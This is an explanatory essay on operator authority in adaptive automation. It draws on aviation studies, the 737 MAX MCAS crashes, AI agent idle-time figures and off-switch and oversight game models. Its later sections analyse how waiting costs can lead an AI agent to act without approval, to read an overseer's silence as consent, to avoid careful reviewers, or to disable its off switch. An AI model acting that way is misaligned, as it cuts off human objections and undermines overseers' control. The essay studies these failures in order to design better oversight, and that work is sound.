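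In *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation under Different Levels of Environmental Stress*, Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) had thirty-six people run a simulated industrial process, with noise as the source of stress. The automation changed in response to events for one group, in response to performance for another, and only when the operator chose for the third. None of the three arrangements gave clearly better performance. People who controlled the changes themselves managed the system more actively and reported more self-confidence. Those under the performance trigger reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than the other groups. This trigger is the one most likely to penalise slow work, so its effect on how people feel deserves some weight, even without a measured loss of performance.

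Two experiments that O'Hara and Higgins review support human control more clearly. Kidwell and colleagues had students supervise several autonomous vehicles. The students performed better and felt more confident when they commanded the changes themselves than when their performance triggered them, but their workload was also higher. Li and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm whose automation could change either at the operator's command or in response to a change in performance. The operator could override any change the machine made. This combination led to better performance and lower workload than the alternatives. The students preferred commanding changes themselves to having performance trigger them, partly because unexpected changes sometimes confused them.

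Li's result suggests that the system can help an overloaded operator first and still leave the final decision to her. But an override protects her only if she can use it in time, which for an action like a deletion means before it happens.

### Forced and voluntary handoffs among army aviators

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested 24 professional pilots at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The pilots worked on four tasks at once: responding to lights, following radio instructions, keeping a moving circle on target, and balancing fuel between tanks. Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, one for every combination of two kinds of handoff and two kinds of display.

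A computer model estimated workload from the combination of tasks on the screen. When the estimate rose too high, the voluntary version turned a switch red to suggest automating a task, and the pilot decided whether to do so. The forced version automated the task itself, and the pilot could not refuse or reverse the change. The transparent display included a panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching, which the opaque display omitted. The automation performed at about 80 to 85% on each task, roughly the level of a novice or slightly better.

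The table gives a selection of the average results. The last column reports the statistical test for handoff method after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary | Effect of handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | None detected |
| Radio task score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | Better if voluntary |
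| Awareness: perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | Better if forced |
| Awareness: comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | Better if voluntary |
| Awareness: projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | None detected |
| Time looking at the fuel task while automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 | Less if voluntary |
| Trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | None detected |

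Voluntary handoffs improved performance most clearly on the radio task. Scores on the other three tasks did not differ reliably between handoff methods, and neither did heart or pupil measurements. A combined test of ten workload measures also found no overall effect of handoff method. The experiment therefore did not show that forced handoffs reduce a busy pilot's workload, although they are meant to spare the pilot the effort of deciding.

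Pilots had much better comprehension, or understanding of what was going on, with voluntary handoffs, but better perception, or ability to report the current state of the tasks, with forced ones. Part of the difference in comprehension may come from the questions. One sample question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, which gave an advantage to pilots who had flipped the switches themselves. Knowing this is useful, but it is narrower than a general understanding of the situation.

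Vogl and colleagues conclude that voluntary handoffs increase trust. A combined test of trust measures found an effect of handoff, but the questionnaires showed none. The evidence comes mainly from where the pilots looked, on the assumption that people watch an automated task less when they trust it. Of the individual measures, only the time spent looking at the fuel task was significant after correction. Trust is also only one possible cause of the difference in monitoring, since pilots may have had good reason to watch a fallible system more closely when they couldn't take the task back.

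The findings about displays are harder to use. Vogl and colleagues report that transparent displays raised workload by making multitasking and monitoring worse, and that opaque displays improved projection, the pilots' ability to predict what would happen next. But with the scoring reversed as the notes describe, the printed averages for multitasking and monitoring were better under transparent displays, as were those for projection in the table above. Only the comprehension averages fit the stated conclusion. Unless the notes or the averages contain an error, the data do not support the recommendation to use opaque displays by default. This problem doesn't affect the preference for voluntary handoffs.

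The modelled load of the tasks was the trigger, so no pilot lost a task for being slow. The forced version also gave pilots no time to veto, so the experiment compared consent with outright takeover. It can't show how pilots would have done with ten seconds to refuse.

### What the nuclear regulator's review establishes

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation generally improves task performance. Many studies support this, but several compared adaptive help with no help, so any automation might have produced the same gain. Wilson and Russell's study, which found a 50% improvement with uncrewed aircraft, is one of these. The better experiments also tested automation that stayed at one level. In one, by Parasuraman and colleagues, students supervising uncrewed vehicles noticed changes on a map more often with help triggered by their performance than with constant help, and reported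 less workload.

The review's findings on awareness and workload are mixed. Adaptive automation tends to reduce workload compared with manual control, but O'Hara and Higgins expect it to increase workload compared with automation that stays the same, because people have to keep track of the changes. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that switching harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when a workload trigger is most likely to cause a switch.

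Taking back a task from time to time might help people notice when automation fails, but O'Hara and Higgins found only one experiment that tested this directly. In that experiment, failure detection improved by about 66% after a period of manual work. Most participants in the studies they reviewed were students using simplified simulations, and few adaptive systems had reached real workplaces.

The review covers lost authority in much less detail. It reports that operators generally prefer to command the changes themselves, and it describes how they react when a machine overrules them. In a driving simulator, Itoh and Inagaki tested a system that took over the steering to prevent a collision. It was the most effective version they compared, but drivers rated it lower than the versions that only warned them or stiffened the wheel. O'Hara and Higgins do not report how often a transfer cut short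 a human decision that would have been correct. That figure would show what operators lose when a machine takes over. Average task performance can hide this loss, because transfers that help in nineteen routine cases and block one vital objection may still raise the average score.

The regulator has design guidance instead of such measurements. Under this guidance, automation that can change without a request should notify operators early enough for them to override the change if necessary, and should identify the trigger. The guidance does not cover how to set the threshold or how long a new arrangement should last, and O'Hara and Higgins found little research on either. Nuclear industry practice was more cautious than the research. The adaptive systems O'Hara and Higgins describe changed their level of automation at the operator's command, and one of them, General Electric's system for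 normal operations, returned to manual control when it detected an abnormal condition.

### When a delay justifies a transfer

Measuring an operator's delay can help estimate h, the chance that the operator won't decide in time, but not the probability that the machine is right or the harm from waiting or acting wrongly. A delay justifies transferring authority only when those other quantities already put the decision close to the threshold for transfer, as in the last row of the takeoff table.

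For the shop's unused column, waiting for the overseer is much better than deleting it without her approval. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the column is safe to delete, and that keeping it for another day causes a thousandth of the loss of a wrong deletion. If a wrong deletion counts as a loss of 1, acting now has an expected loss of 0.05, while waiting for an overseer who is certain to be late has an expected loss of about 0.001. The agent may remind her, but it has no good reason to decide for her, even if she takes all afternoon.

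The stolen password is different because waiting does harm, while blocking the password by mistake would only lock one employee out until somebody restores access. If the evidence of theft is good, the agent should be allowed to act after a short silence, or even at once. It should have authority only for the step that can't wait, which is blocking the password, and leave the overseer to decide whether to close the account. She should be able to lift the block with one click.

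Even in an emergency, evidence that the operator is actively checking should count against transferring authority to the automation, provided there is still time to use what the operator finds. A driver who looks for the obstacle may know something the sensor hasn't detected. If a collision is four seconds away, the car could brake gently while the driver looks, but with one second left it has to brake hard because even a correct objection would come too late.

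## Why operators are surprised when automation changes by itself

An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain. A driver can feel the car brake for an obstacle he can't see, but many changes in automation are much harder to notice. An autopilot can switch from one way of flying to another while only a few letters change on a display, and the pilots may go on planning around the old setting. Researchers worked out how these surprises arise by studying airliners, where the automation followed fixed rules. Automation that adapts to its operator adds another source of surprise, because the operator herself can be the cause of a change.

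### How the operator's picture goes out of date

A mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a crash near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew of an Airbus A320 meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as fast as that angle requires at a typical approach speed. The displays for the two modes looked very similar, and the crew did not recognise the problem in time. This was a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another.

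The Strasbourg crew had selected the wrong mode themselves. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) also describes indirect mode changes, in which the automation switches modes because of earlier pilot inputs, its own logic and the conditions it senses. The pilots still believe the old mode is active and base their next decisions on that belief. They seldom discover the mismatch from the displays, and usually notice only when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off.

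The later operators notice a mode change, the less time they have to correct it. Suppose a mode change will take an aircraft into another aircraft's airspace after 20 seconds. A crew that notices the change on the display after 3 seconds has 17 seconds to correct it, while a crew that notices only when the aircraft passes its assigned altitude, say at 16 seconds, has 4 seconds.

Woods and Sarter found that surprises are most likely when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users do not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. They call such automation "strong but sometimes silent", where "strong" refers to its authority and "silent" to its lack of useful feedback. Pilots asked questions about it such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?"

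Silent automation can cause trouble even when its mode stays the same. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can correct the uneven lift without showing how much it is correcting, so the crew sees a steady flight. Once the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, the pilots have to take over an aircraft that is already difficult to control. Woods and Sarter point out that a human co-pilot would have mentioned the increasing effort much earlier.

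### The evidence from simulators, surveys and accidents

Woods and Sarter drew on interviews, surveys, incident reports and their own simulator studies. In full-mission simulations, crews had various problems that the researchers could link to automation design and training. The same problems occasionally occurred in airline service, usually without serious consequences, but they contributed significantly to a small number of accidents. Pilots' expertise usually stopped these problems early, before they could escalate, which explains how a common weakness can cause few crashes. The findings do not show how often surprises occur per flight.

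Vakil and Hansman, whose 2000 study Gawron reviews, measured the complexity of automated systems in four Boeing airliners by counting the independent paths through their logic. They also surveyed 93 pilots online (89 airline and four military), who had an average of 10,250 flight hours. The mode transitions with extremely high path counts were also the ones the pilots found problematic. Since the two methods agreed, mode transitions are probably a real source of trouble. But pilots who answer an online survey about complexity may have had more trouble with it than other pilots, so the survey is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

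Australia's air safety bureau surveyed pilots in 1998. According to Gawron, the pilots did not consider the level of automation excessive, but they reported difficulty selecting modes and keeping track of which one was active. They were sometimes unaware of what the autopilot was doing, and they described entering false data to make the automation do what they wanted.

Researchers disagree about where the fault lies. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasts an account that judges an individual's thinking against a norm with one in which people and machines make sense of a situation together. If the pilot's thinking fell short, more training seems to be the answer, but a failure of coordination between pilot and machine also calls for changes to the machine.

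### When the operator sets off the change

With ordinary automation, a pilot can learn at least some of the conditions for a mode change. For example, the autopilot levels off at the selected altitude, and the pilot can see both that setting and the altimeter. Adaptive automation may respond to her brain activity, her pupils or her speed of work. She can't watch her own pupils widen, and she may not know how close she is to the threshold for a change. To predict the next change, she would need to understand how the automation works and how it is estimating her state.

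An overseer may cause the change by slowing down to think. Suppose the online shop's agent normally waits for her approval (the consent rule), but switches to acting unless she vetoes within 60 seconds (the exception rule) whenever her last three answers took more than 40 seconds on average. She answers two routine requests in 30 and 35 seconds, then spends 70 seconds on one that looks odd. Her average rises to 45 seconds, so the agent switches to the exception rule. The next request also looks odd and would take her 70 seconds to check, but the agent acts after 60.

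If she had answered the unusual request in 50 seconds, the average would have been 38, and the agent would have waited for her next answer. The agent entered this mode because she spent 20 more seconds thinking about that request, and this changed how it interpreted her silence on another.

Such a system could also get worse through feedback. An unexpected change gives the overseer something else to work out, which slows her next answer and gives the system more evidence that she can't keep up. Whether this happens in practice depends on the thresholds and on how long each change lasts. The loop follows from the rule in this example, but showing how often it affects real overseers would take an experiment.

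### Billings and Woods against adaptive automation

In 1994, Woods and Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, objected that adaptive automation could make aircraft less predictable to their pilots. Such automation would make more changes that the pilot had not asked for, which is one of the conditions for surprise.

One finding that supports this objection is what Woods and Sarter call the escalation principle: the more trouble there is in a process, the more monitoring, communication and attention it requires. If automation is awkward to manage, it therefore adds work at the busiest moments. A workload trigger is designed to act at those moments, so the pilot has to notice and understand a new division of work when she has the least attention to spare.

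Woods and Sarter also criticise designs in which either the machine does the whole task or the person takes it back entirely. In these designs, the machine works without using what the person knows about the situation, or the person takes over a deteriorating situation without the machine's help. Adaptive automation that hands over whole tasks has the same weakness, and it also uses a sensor reading to determine when the handover happens.

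Defenders of adaptive automation start from the failures of fixed automation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, point out that pilots who only supervise can lose track of the system and lose their manual skills. Automation that sometimes returns tasks to them could keep them involved and in practice.

To address unrequested changes, Parasuraman and colleagues propose that the pilot act as an executive who approves the level of automation, with the system acting alone only when inaction would have immediate, dire consequences. This would remove most of the unpredictability, because the pilot would know about nearly every change. But she would also have to answer more questions while busy, and Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that requiring consent affects workload. Because of the emergency exception, she could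 also still be surprised when she has the least time to recover.

In 1992, neither side had much direct evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues described the design guidance of the time as mostly "armchair" analysis and said that little work had tested whether pilots could use adaptive aids efficiently. Gawron reports an experiment by Parasuraman and others in which 24 students did tracking, monitoring and fuel-management tasks. Adaptive automation improved their performance with no apparent drawback, but the improvement was significant only in the early trials and shrank with practice. This makes it a weak argument for using adaptive automation with professional pilots. The lack of an apparent drawback is some evidence against Billings and Woods, although students doing three familiar tasks had few chances to meet the rare combinations of events that cause serious surprises.

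In the later experiment with army aviators, comprehension was better with voluntary handoffs than with forced ones, which favours automation that changes only with the operator's consent. Billings and Woods's objection is therefore strongest against systems that change control without asking, and much weaker against those that only suggest a change.

### Three seconds and five seconds in the Boeing 737 MAX

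Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show how a design can contain a wrong assumption about how quickly people respond, even if the system does not adapt to them. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a program that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It activated only in manual flight with the wing flaps up, when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Its timing followed the same fixed rule for every pilot on every flight, and it did not measure pilots' workload or learn from their response times.

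Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The sensor that supplied MCAS was reading about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT) states that Boeing followed US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance in assuming that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds.

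MCAS moved the stabiliser 0.81 degrees in three seconds. At that rate, it took just over nine seconds to reach its low-speed limit of 2.5 degrees and about two seconds to reach its high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees. KNKT found that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had covered only the high-speed limit.

The three-second figure also appears in FAA guidance on testing autopilot failures. KNKT explains that in tests for flight phases such as climb and cruise, the pilot should begin recovery no sooner than three seconds after recognising the failure. This delay keeps the test from being too easy. It does not measure how long surprised pilots take to understand an unfamiliar fault.

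Pilots could stop MCAS with thumb switches that move the stabiliser electrically. Using the switches was the expected response, but it also reset MCAS, which could act again five seconds after the pilot released them if the sensor still gave a high reading. According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would use the switches to reverse each movement. Boeing did not test that assumption in the simulator.

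The table shows four cycles from KNKT's record of the accident flight, in minutes and seconds after 23:00 UTC.

| MCAS starts | Captain starts trimming | Captain stops | MCAS starts again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26:17 | 26:20 | 26:24 | 26:29 |
| 26:45 | 26:48 | 26:54 | 26:59 |
| 27:15 | 27:19 | 27:24 | 27:29 |
| 27:29 | 27:33 | 27:39 | 27:44 |

In these cycles, the captain began trimming within three or four seconds, close to the assumed time, and MCAS started again five seconds after he stopped. He had been slower at first. When MCAS first activated, he pulled back on the control column in less than two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The second time, he took eight. KNKT considers the delay understandable because the crew were reacting to the force on the column and did not know MCAS was causing it. The flight manuals and training had not mentioned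 MCAS.

Pulling the column was a reasonable first response. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues) explains that a switch under the cockpit floor normally stops the electric trim motor when a pilot moves the column against the trim. The design disabled that switch while MCAS was active. The same pull would stop unwanted trim from the autopilot but not from MCAS, and the pilots had no way to tell which system was moving the stabiliser. This behaviour was completely predictable to the designers but looked random to the pilots. Barshi and colleagues classify this as a form of mode error.

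The crew also had other problems to deal with. The captain's control column had been shaking since take-off to warn of a stall, and other alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The first officer struggled to find the right checklist while air traffic control gave them eight heading changes. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports that Boeing's simulator tests for this hazard reproduced the stabiliser's movement but left out the other alerts that the same sensor fault would cause. The tests therefore measured responses to a much clearer problem than the one the crews faced.

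A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They pulled on the column within two or three seconds, so the assumed response time of three seconds was a fair estimate of how soon a pilot would start to react. But the crew, which included a third pilot who warned that the aircraft was diving, needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem, more than seventy times the assumed time. They then switched off the electric trim and flew on safely.

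On the accident flight, the captain kept control through about twenty MCAS activations, then handed over to the first officer without mentioning the repeated trimming. In the next 54 seconds, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for only 10. By then the aircraft was in its final dive. A system that had learned the captain's response times would not have solved this problem, because the first officer was now flying. KNKT also criticised the crew's communication, the first officer's knowledge of the checklist, and the airline's maintenance, so the timing rule was one of several causes.

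The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people. By then, Boeing had published guidance on the fault. After two MCAS activations, the crew discussed the switches that cut off the electric trim, and the flight data are consistent with the crew having used them. But the nose was still trimmed down, and the pilots had to keep pulling back on the column. The electric trim appears to have come back on later. The NTSB reports two brief trim inputs from the pilots, followed five seconds later by another MCAS activation. The crew knew the procedure but did not have enough time and control to recover.

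The NTSB recommended that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly should consider every alert the pilots might face at the same time. The same applies when an AI system learns how quickly its operator responds, because a response time measured during routine work does not show how long a person needs when several things go wrong at once.

### Plans that change between glances

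AI agents can meet all the conditions for surprise that Woods and Sarter identified. Suppose the shop's agent asks to delete an unused column, and the overseer turns to a payment outage. While she is busy, the agent finds that the column is hard to remove, so it copies the rest of the data to a new table and changes its request to ask for deletion of the old table. Each step appears in a log. When the overseer returns, she sees a deletion request, remembers the harmless column, and approves. Her mistake resembles a pilot's mode error because her approval was right for the first plan but not for the second.

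In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) applies the aviation diagnosis to software agents and argues that their mistakes will have larger consequences as people give them more authority. Woods draws on a new analysis by Rayo and colleagues of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents, in which changes in the automation could be hidden or poorly communicated and crews could be unsure which person or system had authority over a function. These events are good reasons to look for the same problems in AI agents, but they can't show how often the problems occur with agents because all eighteen involved aircraft.

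Time pressure is often much lower for agents. Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent that has changed its plan can usually stop before the next irreversible step and lose only time. For most office work, designers can prevent the worst surprises by making an approval expire whenever the plan changes.

An engineer may take longer to notice a problem, however, because a database gives no cue like the force a pilot feels on the column within seconds. If the deleted table contained codes that the finance department uses once a quarter, the mistake could go unnoticed for weeks, perhaps until the backups have expired.

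Agents are also harder for operators to learn than aircraft. An aircraft has a limited number of modes, which its manufacturer can list and an airline can teach, even if training leaves gaps. An agent can make a new plan for each job, and an update to the underlying model may suddenly change its behaviour. Investigators could find the five-second rule in the design of MCAS, but if an agent had learned how long to wait for an overseer, they would have to infer the rule from its behaviour, and the rule might differ between overseers.

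## How waiting for a human becomes a cost to an AI agent

An AI agent may sit idle for minutes or hours while it waits for its overseer to answer a question. Companies that run many agents have begun to measure this idle time, and a designer can include it in the objective that shapes an agent's behaviour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company, which makes the Claude models, logged six hours for every hour that employees worked. About 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for human input, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) in Fortune.

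### What the 80% counts

The figure covers interactive sessions with several turns. *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cautions that the figure describes waiting sessions and does not mean that employees sit idle for 80% of their day.

Elapsed time also includes the hours when the employee is in a meeting or asleep. Suppose the online shop's agent works for three and three-quarter hours, asks a question at six in the evening, and gets its answer at nine the next morning. It has waited for 15 of 18.75 hours, or 80% of the time. The overseer may have needed only two minutes to decide, so the figure doesn't measure how long people deliberate.

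How long an agent waits also depends on how many agents each person oversees. Suppose each agent works for ten minutes, then needs two minutes of its overseer's attention. If she does nothing else, she can answer 30 requests an hour. Six agents with evenly spaced requests keep her fully busy, and each waits two minutes in every twelve, or 17% of its time, while she reviews its request. If she runs 30 agents instead, each gets its two minutes once an hour and spends 83% of its time waiting. She still answers 30 requests an hour, so the extra 24 agents add a lot of idle time and no output.

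Wilmers and colleagues call human attention "the bottleneck for agent output". This is a fair description for engineers and researchers, who could not keep up with their agents even if they did nothing but read. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports the study's estimate that reading one week of agent output at 250 words a minute would take them 424 hours, when a week has 168. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours to read theirs.

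But Hochstein also notices that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Whether a slow step is a problem depends on what counts as output. When a bank requires a second signature on large transfers, the second signatory may well be the slowest step. The bank could speed up its transfers by removing her, but it keeps her because it wants them to be correct. Similarly, the overseer's review is lost time if the shop counts completed database changes, but part of the work if it counts changes that broke nothing.

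Agents still wait when no human is involved. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed one night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app. A manager agent approved each plan, so no human delayed the work, but the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6 hours. The rest was spent on tool calls, such as tests and builds, and on gaps between messages. This was one developer's project on one night, but it suggests that some of the idle time people blame on human review would remain without it.

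Agents can also spend less time waiting by asking for human input less often. Earlier research by Anthropic found that the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 over six months, while its tasks became more complex. The increase could reflect better judgement, fewer checks or both, and it isn't possible to tell which from the count alone.

### Three ways to charge for delay

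Delay affects an agent's behaviour only if the objective it learns or plans from gives a lower score as time passes. Designers have three common ways to set this up.

Discounting is one way that waiting for a human can reduce an agent's reward. The agent's objective multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every time step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99 per minute, a reward that arrives after an hour counts for 0.99^60, or about 55%, of its full value. Designers often use discounting for mathematical convenience, without human review in mind, but it still lowers the value of a reward that is delayed while the agent waits for approval.

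A designer may penalize an agent for each step or minute until it finishes the task. The designer may intend this to stop the agent from wandering, but the penalty also applies while the agent waits for a human to answer.

The third is an explicit penalty for each question the agent sends. The penalty usually represents the interruption to the human.

The table shows what an agent with a task worth 10 points loses under each scheme, with invented rates.

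| Scheme | Overseer answers in 1 minute | Overseer answers in 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting at 0.99 per minute | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per minute | 0.1 | 6 |
| Price of 0.5 per question | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A penalty for each question makes the agent ask less often but gives it no reason to prefer a fast overseer to a slow one. Discounting and time penalties do give it that reason, so a per-question penalty is the safer choice if a designer wants to spare people needless interruptions without pressuring them to decide faster.

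Whether waiting is a cost to an agent also depends on how its training measures time. In many training setups, time advances only when the agent takes a step, and the answer to a question arrives at the next step. An answer that took all night would then be no worse for the agent than one that took a second. For waiting to be a cost in the sense used here, the objective must count real time, or the simulation must make slow answers use up steps.

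### The off-switch game with a waiting cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a simple model that is a starting point for working out how much waiting is worthwhile. In the model, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot wants to maximise that value but is unsure what U is. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

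If the human is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is then never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to each sign of U. Waiting helps because her decision gives the robot information about U, so the robot needs no special rule to make it obedient.

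The original game charges nothing for the wait. To add a waiting cost c, compare the expected value of each choice:

- acting at once gives E[U];
- asking gives E[max(U, 0)] − c, because a rational overseer lets through only the good actions;
- dropping the action gives 0.

Since U always equals max(U, 0) − max(−U, 0), asking beats acting when

E[max(−U, 0)] > c.

The left side is the expected harm that a perfectly informed overseer would prevent. Asking must also be better than dropping the action, which requires E[max(U, 0)] > c. This condition matters only when the action looks bad on average.

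Suppose the shop's agent wants to delete the old column. The deletion is worth +10 with probability 0.9, but there is a 0.1 probability that finance still needs the codes, which would make it worth −40. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 4 = 5. Asking has an expected value of 9 − c, where c is the value lost by waiting, since the overseer stops the bad deletion. So the agent should ask while c is below 4. If each minute of waiting loses one unit, it will consult only people who answer in under four minutes.

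Any positive waiting cost, however small, removes the guarantee that waiting is never worse. Some actions will always look safe enough for the agent to take without asking. That is often sensible, since overseers don't want to approve every log search. But the agent decides when to stop asking based on its own estimate of the harm, which may be overconfident. If the true chance of a bad deletion is 10% and the agent believes it is 2%, it will wait 48 seconds instead of four minutes.

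More generally, an agent waits less when it is more certain about U. Suppose its belief about U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5. With a standard deviation of 15, the preventable harm is about 3.8 units, much as in the example. With a standard deviation of 5, it is about 0.4 units, so the agent will wait only 25 seconds for the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude similarly from the game without waiting costs that designers will find an overconfident agent hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective.

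The result also depends on how waiting reduces the agent's reward. Under discounting at 0.99 per minute, asking gives 0.99^t × 9 after a wait of t minutes, which stays above 5 for about 58 minutes. If the outcomes double to +20 and −80, the agent with the one-unit penalty will wait eight minutes instead of four. The discounting agent will still wait 58 minutes, because discounting shrinks large and small values by the same proportion. An agent trained with discounting will therefore wait no longer before a dangerous action than before a trivial one with the same odds.

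### Why a careful overseer gets fewer questions

Real overseers miss things. Let q be the share of bad actions that the overseer catches and f the share of good ones she wrongly blocks for good. In the example, her review prevents 4q of expected harm and throws away 9f of expected benefit, so the agent should ask when

4q − 9f > c.

An overseer who catches half of the bad deletions and never blocks a good one is worth two units, so the agent will wait two minutes for her. If she also blocks a fifth of the good ones, her review is worth 0.2 units, or twelve seconds. (Real catch rates depend, among other things, on how many requests a reviewer has to answer.)

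Now suppose the agent can choose between two overseers, neither of whom blocks good actions. The quick one skims the request and the careful one checks who still uses the column.

| Overseer | Answer time | Bad actions caught | Value of the review | Net value at 1 unit per minute | Net value at 0.01 units per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 1 minute | 50% | 2 | +1 | +1.99 |
| Careful | 5 minutes | 100% | 4 | −1 | +3.95 |

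With a waiting penalty of one unit per minute, the agent asks the quick overseer its questions. If only the careful overseer is on duty, it deletes the column without asking. The time she spends on a review makes it twice as valuable, but it also leads the agent to ask her fewer questions.

This is the right result if a minute of delay loses the shop one unit, as it might while a thief is using a stolen password. But an old column isn't urgent. If each minute of delay loses the shop only 0.01 units, the shop loses almost four units each time the agent goes ahead without the careful overseer. The inequality is only as reliable as the value of c, and a designer who sets c from a statistic about how long agents sit idle hasn't measured the harm the delay does.

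An overseer who is slow only when something looks wrong should do better. Suppose she takes one minute to approve a sound deletion and eleven to reject a bad one. Her average is two minutes, so consulting her is still worth two units after subtracting the penalty for waiting. But the agent may reconsider while it waits. If it treats her silence after the first minute as mere slowness, it will weigh ten more minutes of waiting against four units of preventable harm and go ahead with the deletion. This would cut off all her objections, as would the veto window learned from an overseer's typical answers.

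Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed fallible humans, using a person who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. For a normally distributed belief with mean μ and variance σ², the robot's gain from waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled).

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. If waiting has a cost c, the whole expression has to exceed c for the robot to wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not wait, since the car knows its task well and the child can't judge its driving. Oversight could fail if an agent treats a competent adult like the toddler just because her objections look random to it. The engineer who remembers that finance needs the codes is responding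 to the action's value, U, but the agent's logs don't contain her reason.

This analysis assumes an agent that maximises its objective exactly, and whether trained agents come close is an empirical question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their game is limited because the agent can learn about U only from the human. If the agent could learn about U in some other way, it might prefer to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

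### When both sides pay the same price

The off-switch game covers one decision, and *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the idea to a long series. At each step, a fixed pretrained system proposes an action. The agent chooses to "play" (carry it out) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she oversees. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate what would make an agent submit to review when nothing forces it to.

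Their main guarantee requires two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that whenever only one player changes behaviour, a single shared function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that player's own expected score. The second is the ask-burden assumption, which says that the human gains nothing from being asked beyond what the potential already includes.

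Under these assumptions, if the agent does better by switching from asking to playing at some point, the human cannot do worse. This is because the agent's gain equals the rise in the potential, and the human's score changes by that rise plus an amount that can't be negative under the ask-burden assumption.

The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same score. Overman and Bayati use one that subtracts a penalty for each unsafe action, question and act of oversight. With a shared score, the guarantee is almost a tautology, since whatever helps one player helps the other. More informatively, they also proved that if any safe way of playing exists, the safe way with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the penalties by changing alone without giving up safety. If each correction loses at most ε in performance, the total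 loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99.

The ask-burden assumption may not always hold. Research on operators outside the control loop found that people who only watch lose track of the process. Occasional questions may keep the shop's overseer familiar with the database, but the agent's score doesn't include that benefit. If so, she gains from being asked in a way the theorem rules out, and an agent could improve its own score by asking less while she slowly becomes worse at her job.

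A penalty for waiting that only the agent bears breaks the shared structure more directly. Overman and Bayati studied scores that have a common part plus private parts of at most κ per step. In that case, when the agent prefers to play, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With private parts of up to 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, the bound is 40. In their gridworld, the penalty for entering lava is 50. So even when the private parts are small at each step, the theorem no longer rules out harm nearly as bad as the accident the system is there to prevent, though actual losses may be far smaller.

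Cooperation can also fail in a way that no theorem about scores can reveal. If both players share a score that penalizes asking far too heavily, they will agree to skip the review. This counts as serving the human in the model, where "the human" is whoever has that score, but the actual overseer may disagree.

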